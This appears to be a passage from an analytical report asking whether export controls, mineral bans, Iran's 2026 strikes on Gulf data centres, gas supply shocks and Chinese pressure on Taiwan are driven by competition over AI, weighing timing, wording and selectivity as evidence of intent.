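The clearest cases of measures aimed at AI are American. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, released rules restricting sales to China of advanced computing chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the rules a year later. The performance thresholds were too high for ordinary phone and laptop chips to reach, and BIS changed them in 2023 after Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below them, as one would expect if officials wanted to restrict AI computing and kept checking whether the rules did so.

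The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a similar purpose in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It says BIS has expanded the controls "in fits and starts" to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute for frontier AI models, whether for military or civilian use. The case that AI is a cause is stronger for these controls than for any other measure on chips. They began under one president and continued under another, and in 2022 Washington did not offer to lift them as part of a deal.

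Trade and export measures on chips have not always been consistent. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to China. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption that it would refuse such licences with case-by-case decisions. The chips would presumably pass through the United States first for testing and be subject to a 25% tariff, according to the law journal article *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and opponents argue that they give away the American lead. Both sides appeal to the AI race, and if the same motive can explain both selling the chips and refusing to sell them, knowing the motive doesn't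 help much in predicting the policy.

The newest control closed a gap that had existed since the controls began. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that letting a foreigner use a computer remotely did not count as an export. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this, which took effect three days later.

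The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed that also reflects the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. A small firm renting a few dozen chips stays well below it, but a company training a large language model does not. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Washington thinks the chips are too likely to be passed on from there.

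The rule's exemptions also indicate its aims. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule spares recommendation systems, the programs that choose which videos or products a user sees, although they run on the same processors as chatbots. This exemption fits an attempt to restrict the development of more capable AI while leaving online shopping alone. It would make no sense if the drafters had wanted to hurt Chinese internet companies in general. Companies with headquarters in the United States are also exempt from the licences for the five countries if their suppliers file reports. That protects the overseas business of American cloud companies, so the rule also has a commercial side.

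### Who wrote the November rule, and why then

The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council rather than to BIS, and describes the rule's aim as stopping companies from getting around existing controls. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS may have publicly credited others because it wanted to distance itself from the rule.

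Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, describes in detail the background to the rule, a quarrel inside the administration. The Democrats won the congressional elections of 3 November. Within a week, leaks revealed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Reports followed that Commerce had paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that it had put off blacklisting Megaspeed despite pressure from the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and others. Huang resigned, and the rule came out days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Huang.

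The most likely explanation is that concern about Chinese AI produced the rule, and the scandal determined when it appeared and who got to write it. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but officials had been working on it for longer. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that industry might see a draft as early as September, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The timing suggests domestic politics, and an analyst who knew only the date might have concluded that the rule was about Huang.

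Rhodium has estimated how much difference such controls could make. Its measure is the compute gap, the ratio of the compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In its transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent compute through the big American cloud companies, and the gap peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027. In its enforcement scenario, Washington polices remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which raises the gap in 2027 from 6 to 12. By 2030 the result depends heavily on whether China manages to make enough chips of its own:

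| Compute gap in 2030 | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional scenario | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforcement scenario | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two scenarios is most likely. The estimates are not evidence of intent, but Rhodium's argument about why people want the controls is relevant to it. American advocates of tight controls support them because of the AI race. They believe that AI systems may soon build their own successors, and that the country ahead in compute at that moment could gain a decisive lead. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia hardware requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of power has reached China despite the controls.

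### China's answer in minerals

On 3 December 2024, the day after the American package that restricted high-bandwidth memory, China's commerce ministry issued Announcement No. 46. It barred exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle" and ordered closer checks on who would use exported graphite. Anyone in a third country who passed the goods on to an American buyer could also face prosecution. The Chinese text, reprinted in 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026), mentions neither chips nor AI. The ministry cited national security and the duty to prevent the spread of weapons.

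Almost everyone took the ban as retaliation for the American chip curbs, and a gap of one day is hard to explain otherwise. So AI competition had a part in causing a measure whose text never mentions AI. Whether it was the cause in a stronger sense depends on how China reacts when the provocation is something else. China has answered several kinds of American measure with minerals or other controlled goods since then, and the law firm Pillsbury has tabulated which of the earlier controls survived the 2025 truce:

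| Date | What China restricted | For whom | What the United States had just done | Under the truce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials, graphite | United States | Tightened chip controls | Suspended, except for military buyers |
| February 2025 | Tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum, indium | All countries | Imposed a 10% tariff | Kept |
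| April 2025 | Seven rare earths and their magnets | All countries | Announced "reciprocal" tariffs | Kept |
| October 2025 | More rare earths, some foreign-made goods, batteries, superhard materials | All countries | Issued the affiliates rule | Suspended |
| August 2026 | Drones, their parts and technology | United States | Acted against Chinese firms through its telecoms and homeland security agencies | Came later |

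China answered an American chip control and an American tariff in much the same way, by restricting mineral exports. The December 2024 ban that followed the chip control was stricter on paper, since it was nearly total and applied only to the United States. But the licensing rules China introduced in April 2025 in response to the tariff did far more damage, because so many factories need rare-earth magnets. These cases give little support to the idea that Beijing reacts more strongly when AI is at stake. A habit of answering any American restriction with one on minerals is enough to explain the ban.

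The ministry is also sometimes open about retaliating. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the ministry's spokesperson listed the new drone controls among countermeasures to the acts of two named American agencies. The ministry drew no such link in the December 2024 notice, perhaps with the WTO's national-security exception in mind.

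China suspended its general ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States on 9 November 2025 as part of the Busan truce. Its 2023 licensing rules for both metals stayed in place, so American buyers still needed a licence but again had some chance of getting one.

### A notice that names AI

The October 2025 entry in the table includes a notice that does name AI. China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to get Beijing's permission before shipping certain goods between countries outside China. It covered magnets and sputtering targets (which chipmakers use to coat wafers with thin metal films), wherever they were made, if listed Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value.

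Under the notice, the ministry would refuse applications for foreign military users, for weapons of mass destruction and for anything that might strengthen a military. It would decide case by case on goods for making logic chips of 14 nm or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials for either, and on goods for research on AI with potential military uses. Humanitarian shipments, for example after a natural disaster, needed no licence, but exporters had to report them within ten working days.

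Judging by its wording alone, Beijing's rare earth notice targets advanced chips and military AI, among other things. It mentions both, though a rule about rare earths did not have to. But there are several reasons to doubt that Beijing issued it because of AI.

The Chinese notice borrowed heavily from American export rules, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Its claim over foreign-made goods, its minimum share of value and its treatment of subsidiaries that are at least half owned all have American models, and its technical thresholds closely resemble the ones BIS uses for chips and AI. In 2022, BIS set its threshold for logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and for storage memory at 128 layers, half the Chinese figure. The ministry would have copied the clause on AI whether it wanted to show Washington what its own rules felt like or was worried about American AI,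 so we can't infer its motive from the clause.

The notice also treated AI fairly mildly. The ministry would refuse military buyers but only review requests from AI researchers. If the main purpose had been to hold back a rival's AI, one would expect at least a presumption against the AI chip industry, especially since the ministry wrote one for others.

Most of the other measures Beijing took in the same few days were not specific to AI. The commerce ministry issued seven announcements at once, including controls on lithium batteries and synthetic diamond, and blacklisted makers of anti-drone equipment. Other agencies announced fees on American ships and an antitrust investigation of the American chip designer Qualcomm. Geopolitechs attributes Beijing's anger mainly to the affiliates rule, which applied to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms in every industry. The ministry had condemned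 that rule about an hour after its publication and promised "necessary measures". The ministry's blacklisting of TechInsights has a closer connection to AI, since the firm's engineers had taken apart a Huawei AI processor in 2024 and found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix.

On the day China announced No. 61, Baskaran (2025) pointed out in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* that the notice strengthened China's bargaining position before Trump and Xi met. Later events fit that view. China suspended the notice on 7 November 2025, before its rules on foreign-made goods had taken effect, and the United States stayed the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025). China's pause covered the clause on AI along with the controls on batteries and diamond grinding wheels. In November 2026 Beijing extended the pause, which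 covers six notices including No. 61, to 10 January 2027 (Makhana Mornings, *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10*, 2026).

A text that names AI proves that its drafters were targeting AI, but not that they would have done nothing without it. In this case they probably would have done something very similar. That conclusion would change if it turned out that Beijing had offered to drop the notice in return for AI chips, because AI would then have been the bargaining purpose as well as a target. This is not far-fetched, since Trump announced the H200 sales a month after the pause, but the exchange both governments made public covered tariffs, port fees and the affiliates rule.

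### The test of November 2026

The remote-access rule came out eleven days before China's suspension of the gallium ban was due to expire on 27 November 2026. On 17 November, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from the consensus between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if it persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. Beijing could have retaliated easily by letting the suspension lapse, which would have restored the ban without a new announcement. Instead, the ministry extended the suspension on 24 November, to 27 January 2027.

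Analysts disagreed about what the extension meant. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American foreign-policy institute, thought it was mostly about timing. She told Voice of America that the extension lasted only two months and brought the suspension roughly into line with the end of the tariff deal (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, carried by Alaska Native News, 2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese commerce ministry institute, described the extension to Global Times as a sign of goodwill.

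In the Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official for East Asia, thought China had probably planned the extension before Nvidia brought Huang back. He thought it might have announced the extension some days early to send Trump a message, because Beijing regards Huang as a supporter of chip sales to China. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai thought the extension had nothing to do with rewarding Huang's return. In his view, Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce while holding on to a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Zhou was more guarded with the Straits Times than he had been with the Chinese newspaper, saying that China had many options and was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted. The Straits Times added that Xi also has a domestic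 reason for patience, because he wants calm relations with Washington before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

Wilder's theory holds only if Beijing tied the minerals to AI chips, at least loosely, while Zhao's holds only if it kept them apart. The extension slightly favours Zhao's theory. Suppose a government using minerals as a weapon in the AI contest would have extended the suspension 50% of the time, to see how strictly Washington enforced the rule, and one treating them as part of a tariff truce would have extended it 85% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.7 in favour of the truce. These percentages are invented, but the ratio is hard to make large because a patient government and an indifferent one would both have extended the suspension.

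Waiting was also reasonable, because the new rule had not yet done much harm. According to a think-tank forecast quoted by The Straits Times, rented overseas data centres were expected to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, but those already serving Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The tariff truce runs out on 10 January, and the day after China's announcement Washington said it planned a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess factory capacity. If Beijing lets the gallium ban return on 27 January, the tariff will be at least as good an explanation as AI. If the ban instead returned in the weeks after 17 February, with the truce renewed and Chinese firms losing their rented chips, its return would be much harder to explain without AI.

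## What do military strikes that hit chip supplies and data centres reveal about their aims?

Analysts can read the text of an export ban, but they have to infer the aim of an air strike from what the attacker hit, when it struck and what it said afterwards. War also does a great deal of damage that nobody planned. In 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran threatened the AI industry by bombing data centres in the Gulf, apparently on purpose, and by cutting off a gas that chipmakers need, probably without giving them much thought.

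### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Debris from another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Banking, payment and delivery services in the region failed. RUSI describes the strikes as the first physical attack on a public cloud, meaning data centres whose owner rents computing to customers.

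Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which runs most of the country's missiles and drones, has given different reasons at different times. In March the Fars news agency, which has links to the Guards, reported that they had hit the Bahrain site deliberately, to find out what part such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. If RUSI is right about the debris, Fars was describing an accident as deliberate. The Americans did use AWS for military work. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this included running Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, for some intelligence tasks, but it is unclear whether the strikes interrupted any of this work.

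On 31 March the Guards came closest to giving AI itself as a reason. They named 18 companies as targets and called American technology and AI firms "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). Novara Media's *Iran Threatens to Strike Google and Other US Tech Firms* (2026) reports the warning that, from the evening of 1 April, the firms should expect to lose facilities for every further assassination in Iran. The Guards later singled out Stargate UAE, an AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle among its backers. But there seem to have been more threats than damage in April. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) notes that Amazon's public update of 30 April was still about an earlier strike in the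 UAE.

The two sides later agreed a ceasefire, which President Trump declared over in July. About ten days into the renewed fighting, on 21 July, the Guards announced that they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. This time they said they were retaliating for American strikes on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which Iran was building in its south-west. They also called the site the "digital eye" of US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026).

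Amazon did not confirm the July strike. TechSpot's *US-Iran war permanently damaged Amazon's AWS infrastructure in the Middle East* (2026) reported that in September Amazon told customers it could not restore its Bahrain region and had lost one of its three zones in the UAE. But Kanchwala's *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE* reported that Amazon attributed the damage to the strikes in March. The site the Guards claimed to destroy in July may therefore have already been beyond repair. Striking it again would do little to reduce anyone's compute, though it could still serve as a show of retaliation.

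### Why Iran might have done it

RUSI's researchers think Iran may have wanted to make the war expensive for its enemies. Gulf governments have spent years presenting their countries as safe places to invest, and American technology companies drive much of the US stock market, so a few drones could hurt both the Gulf and Trump's economic agenda. Iran may also have wanted to weaken the American and Israeli armed forces, to learn which of their systems failed when a data centre went down, or to make ordinary people feel the war when their payments stopped working. The researchers say Iran could have had all these aims at once, but they doubt that Iran knew whether either military was using the sites it hit.

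Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, written for the Middle East Institute in Washington, gives AI a larger role, arguing that Iran wanted investors to doubt whether the Gulf was stable enough for its AI projects. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing between them. He thinks Iran's attempt failed because the Gulf still has state money, cheap energy and a location close to users in South Asia and East Africa. Brookfield, a large investor, has confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund will go ahead.

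Soliman may well be right about the result of the strikes, but he infers Iran's purpose mostly from what they could have done to the Gulf's plans. Heuer described this shortcut when he explained why victims think they know an attacker's goals.

Shaimaa Al-Mursi, a specialist on Iran, told The New Arab that Tehran wanted technology companies to lobby Washington to keep their Gulf data centres separate from military work. On that view, Iran attacked the companies to influence how the United States fought.

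Each explanation implies something different about what Iran should have done:

| Possible purpose | What one would expect of Iran | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the cost of the war | Attacks on valuable targets of many kinds | Iranian strikes also hit a gas complex and a Dubai resort |
| Weakening or probing enemy forces | Attacks on sites it knew did military work, and on wherever that work moved next | RUSI doubts that Iran knew what the sites hosted |
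| Disrupting daily life | Attacks on sites that banks and apps relied on | Services of both kinds failed |
| Scaring off AI investors | Attacks on AI campuses, even unfinished ones | The Guards threatened Stargate UAE, but the confirmed damage was to Amazon's general cloud |
| Making companies lobby Washington | A clear statement of how a company could avoid attack | The Guards demanded an end to assassinations, which companies could not promise |

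The evidence fits the first purpose best. Soliman cites figures showing that Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, and that about 400 of them got through. The strikes that damaged three data centres were a tiny part of that. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the Gulf has far more hotels and warehouses than large data centres, and RUSI's researchers think Iran chose the two sites in the UAE deliberately. But a state hitting anything American and expensive would eventually have hit some data centres.

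The threat against Stargate UAE is the best evidence for Soliman's theory. The campus was still mostly a plan and could have done little to help American forces, so the Guards' complaints about intelligence work don't explain why they named it. But making the threat took almost no effort or risk, and they may have chosen Stargate simply because it was famous and had American backers.

There is also reason to doubt the Guards' own explanations. A force worried about AI-assisted killings would naturally list Palantir, which makes software that the American armed forces use for targeting, but it is harder to see why it would list Apple. The Guards also had a legal motive for describing Amazon's sites as military. The laws of war protect civilian data centres, but they allow an attack on one that also does military work if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. A government that had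 bombed a commercial data centre for any reason would therefore be tempted to say that the enemy's forces were using it.

RUSI's researchers think it makes little difference to the strategic effects of the March strikes whether Iran's leaders or a junior commander ordered them, but it matters a great deal for judging motive. The supreme leader had just died, and a local officer working through a list of American-owned buildings may have had no view about AI.

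If the Guards meant what they said on 31 March, AI was a target, because they were trying to damage a rival's military use of it. But they would still have been responding to the killings, which they demanded should stop. That differs from a fear of falling behind in AI. A state with that fear would worry most about the data centres where developers train new models, and most of the American ones are in the United States, far beyond the range of Iranian drones. The Guards' published reasons concern spying, assassinations and a nuclear plant, not who will build the most capable AI. Iran would probably have attacked the Gulf's data centres even without the AI boom. Amazon opened its Bahrain cloud region in 2019, and the banks and governments that used it made it valuable before the boom began.

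### Helium from Qatar

Iran's attacks also stopped production at Ras Laffan, the Qatari complex that liquefies natural gas for export and extracts helium in the process. According to Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, Qatar's state gas company halted production on 2 March because of drone attacks, and further strikes on 18 and 19 March did damage that will take years to repair and will cut Qatar's annual helium exports by 14%. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked the remaining exports, which Qatar ships through the strait.

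The closure removed about 30% of the world's helium supply. The industry consultant Phil Kornbluth told Scientific American that a surplus of about 15% would make up for half of the loss. The shortage worsened because about 200 of the insulated containers that carry liquid helium, costing some $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East. These containers keep helium cold enough for only 35 to 48 days.

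Chipmakers in East Asia looked badly exposed. South Korea bought about 65% of its imported helium from Qatar. Estimates for Taiwan vary. EPRINC, an American energy research foundation, estimates in *Strait of Hormuz Closure* (2026) that Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers rely on Qatar for up to 50% of their helium. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that nearly 88% of Taiwan's rare-gas imports came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. The 88% figure covers rare gases as a group, which may explain some of the gap.

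The effect on chip production was nevertheless small. In April, TSMC's finance chief said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had several suppliers and a safety stock. He expected no near-term impact on operations, although prices for some gases were likely to rise. By July, the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). In early November, with about 30% of the world's helium supply still cut off, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company closing a plant. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, said that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries.

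The damage was limited partly because chipmaking uses a small share of helium. EPRINC estimates that chips, flat-panel displays and optical fibre together account for 17% of demand. The 70% of supply that remained was therefore about four times what those industries needed, and chipmakers usually get priority. The fabs still had to find new suppliers and pay more.

Iran is very unlikely to have closed the strait because of helium, and would have closed it in much the same way if chipmakers had never needed any. At the contract prices EPRINC gives, Qatar's entire helium output in 2025 was worth between about $0.8 billion and $1.7 billion. EPRINC also estimates that the strait carries a quarter of the world's crude oil supplies and a fifth of its trade in liquefied natural gas, which are worth hundreds of times as much. Iranian officials had been threatening to close the strait since the 1980s.

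The shortage then led other governments to restrict exports, and the aims of those measures are easier to misread. St. John (2026) reports in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* that Russia imposed temporary controls on helium in April to protect its domestic supply. China temporarily banned exports on 10 July. China imports most of the helium it uses, and Hsiao interpreted the ban as an attempt to protect its own supply from a long disruption in the Middle East. An analyst who knew only that China had banned exports of a chipmaking gas during a dispute over chips might well have suspected that the ban was aimed at AI.

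### Neon from Ukraine

Something similar had happened four years earlier, when Russia invaded Ukraine and two Ukrainian companies that purified neon for chipmakers stopped work. Neon is the main gas in the lasers of deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older type that still prints most layers of even leading-edge chips. It is a by-product of steelmaking, and the companies purified it partly from gas that Russian steelworks had collected. Reuters calculated in March 2022 that Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa together made 45% to 54% of the neon that the chip industry used.

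The neon shock also did little harm to production, even though it removed about half of the supply, compared with 30% for helium. Prices rose several times over, but no major chipmaker announced a stoppage for lack of neon. After an earlier price jump, when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the industry had built up stocks and found ways to use less of the gas. Chinese producers sold more, and SK hynix said in October 2022 that it was already getting about 40% of its neon from within South Korea. Chipmakers were also lucky that demand for memory chips slumped in the second half of that year, so it is unclear how long they could have run at full capacity on reduced supplies.

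Hardly anyone suggested that Russia invaded Ukraine to stop chip production. The usual explanations are NATO and Putin's view of Ukrainian nationhood, and neither involves the neon that Ukraine supplied to chipmakers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months after the invasion, so a race over chatbots can't have been the cause. If a similar invasion happened today, the physical damage to chipmaking might be identical, but many more people would suspect that AI was the motive.

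Russia later restricted neon deliberately, as leverage, after its invasion had already deprived chipmakers of the gas as a side effect. At the end of May 2022, three months after the invasion, it began requiring special permission to export neon and other noble gases, a rule that was to last until the end of the year. Western governments had by then cut Russia off from many advanced chips, and its trade ministry said the rule would strengthen Russia's market position and help it rebuild broken supply chains.

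### When harm to AI becomes better evidence

Harm to the AI industry is weak evidence that a war is aimed at AI, because the industry now depends on so many inputs that almost any large war will damage one of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 5% chance that a certain war is aimed at AI. If a war aimed at AI would harm the industry 95% of the time, and a war in the same region with a different aim would do so 60% of the time, seeing the harm raises the probability only to about 8%.

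The evidence gets stronger when the attacker is selective, for example by destroying advanced packaging plants and data centres full of AI processors while sparing nearby fabs that make car chips and data centres that banks use. If an attacker aiming at AI would do this 30% of the time and any other attacker only 2% of the time, the same analyst should raise the probability that the attack is aimed at AI from 5% to about 44%. Selectivity is stronger evidence if the attacker gives up a military advantage for it, as when a commander with few missiles left fires them at an AI campus instead of an air base that is launching raids.

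The timing of a strike can also help reveal its aim. Iran's known attacks and claims followed events in the war: the first American and Israeli strikes, the killings, and the bombing of Darkhovin. If a state attacked during a lull in the fighting, a week before a rival was due to finish training a new model, the war would be a poor explanation for the timing. Some proposals for deterring dangerous AI projects involve attacks like this.

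The attacker's next move may be the best evidence of its aim. After the March strikes, Amazon advised its customers to move their work to regions outside the war zone, which cloud customers can do fairly easily. An attacker trying to stop particular AI work would have to find out where it had gone and strike there too, while one that only wanted to hurt Amazon or the UAE could stop after damaging the data centre.

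## Would Chinese pressure on Taiwan be about AI?

A blockade of Taiwan would be harder to interpret than Iran's attacks on the Gulf, because China has wanted the island for decades and now also has reason to care about the chips made there. The Chinese Communist Party has claimed Taiwan since 1949, when it won the civil war on the mainland and the defeated government retreated to the island. Taiwan has governed itself ever since. TSMC's factories there make around 90% of the world's leading-edge chips.

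Analysts who accept all this still disagree about Beijing's motives. Some think chips hardly affect its reasoning. Others think China might want to capture the factories, or disable them to deprive American AI companies of chips. Some worry mainly that fear of American AI might lead Beijing to act years earlier than it otherwise would. And some think AI has raised Taiwan's importance for Washington much more than for Beijing. Several of these claims could be true at once, since a state's reason for going to war can differ from its reason for choosing when to start.

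### A goal older than the industry

Chinese forces shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958. In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, first after the Taiwanese president visited the United States and then as the island prepared for its first direct presidential election. TSMC was founded in 1987, and AI became a large part of its business only in the past few years. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, David Sacks (a Taiwan specialist, not the investor who advised President Trump on AI) argues that Beijing would want the island just as much if it were "a poor, agrarian society".

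McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, agrees with Sacks that chips are a weak motive for an invasion. McCallion works at Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours fewer military commitments, and does not think the United States should risk a war with China over Taiwan's chips. Sacks stresses that the United States has a large stake in keeping the peace there. Because they want different things from Washington, their agreement about Beijing's motives is stronger evidence than agreement between people who shared the same policy goals would be.

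Chinese leaders say much the same in public. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries and that mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). In the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang called unification the Communist Party's "unwavering, historic mission". Neither text mentions chips or AI.

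That silence proves very little, because the ministry evidently omits things that the two sides discussed. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the two governments agreed in May on the importance of AI safety measures, but the ministry's account of the talks doesn't mention AI.

Xi's visit to Washington in September is a slightly better test because this time the ministry published his remarks on AI. Its account has the same title as the one from May, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Xi said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" in AI, and that AI must stay under human control. He then asked Washington to oppose Taiwan's independence. If Beijing saw pressure on Taiwan as a way to loosen American chip controls, Xi could have hinted at it here, but the published account contains no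 such hint. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the meeting launched an official dialogue on AI but left both Taiwan and technology competition unresolved.

Military exercises are better evidence than speeches, since they take money and effort and happen on particular days. China held six large ones around Taiwan between 2022 and 2025:

| Exercise | What had happened shortly before |
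|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei |
| April 2023 | Taiwan's president met Pelosi's successor in California |
| May 2024 | A new Taiwanese president, Lai Ching-te, took office |
| October 2024 | Lai gave a National Day speech |
| April 2025 | Lai had called China a "foreign hostile force" |
| December 2025 | Washington announced arms sales worth about $11 billion |

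Each of these large Chinese exercises followed a political event, while none followed the American chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023. December 2024 is harder to judge, because Taiwan counted about 90 Chinese naval and coast guard ships in nearby waters a week after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. But Lai had also just toured the Pacific, with stops in Hawaii and Guam, and such trips usually anger Beijing.

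The pattern supports the unification explanation. But planners need weeks or months to prepare an exercise of this size, so the speech or visit may only have influenced the timing of one they already intended to hold.

### Would China want to run the factories?

Some Americans have worried that China would invade Taiwan to take TSMC. McCallion quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who feared in 2021 that the United States could go from two generations ahead in chips to two behind if China absorbed Taiwan. McCallion also quotes the Chinese economist Chen Wenling, who said in 2022 that "we must seize TSMC". Chen was talking about what China should do if the West imposed sanctions on it like those on Russia, so the remark describes a response to a crisis more than a reason for starting one.

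Nobody has a good answer to how China would keep captured factories running, and McCallion calls them "a hollow prize". Fighting could damage the factories, and many of the engineers might leave or refuse to work. The machines also need constant maintenance and spare parts. ASML is the best-known supplier, but Sacks points out that three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, also make equipment that chipmakers cannot replace, such as tools that deposit very thin layers of material or find tiny defects. The US government could forbid these companies to help.

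These arguments date from 2022 and 2023 and depend on China still needing foreign tools. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet made working chips. Captured factories would be worth more to China if it could build and service such machines itself, but that ability is probably still some years away.

Beijing's behaviour also counts slightly against the idea that its pressure on Taiwan is about AI. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that a government hoping to take over TSMC would be unlikely to consider barring Chinese firms from using foreign foundries. This is only weak evidence, because the rule is still a proposal and American restrictions already keep Chinese firms from having most AI chips made in Taiwan.

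Chinese officials' public statements about TSMC are more about loyalty than technology. A 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal proposed that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's plants to make the island less attractive to an invader. By 2023 Chinese state media were describing an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and Qin Gang, then foreign minister, publicly asked why Washington was secretly drawing one up. Sacks thinks Beijing was trying to make the Taiwanese distrust the United States. A government that wanted the island to give up would do that whether or not it had any interest in the factories.

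### From silicon shield to target

Taiwanese leaders sometimes call the chip industry a "silicon shield" because, in their view, China and the United States both depend on it too much to risk a war. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, Sacks accepts that the industry makes an attack more expensive but doubts that this would be enough to prevent one. He writes that if Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack whatever the economic damage.

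Pham and Scholten defend a modified version of the silicon shield. Their research finds that trade in goods that are hard to replace still discourages armed conflict. They argue that the whole network of Dutch, Japanese and American suppliers protects Taiwan, not TSMC alone. They call this network a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers overlapped their shields.

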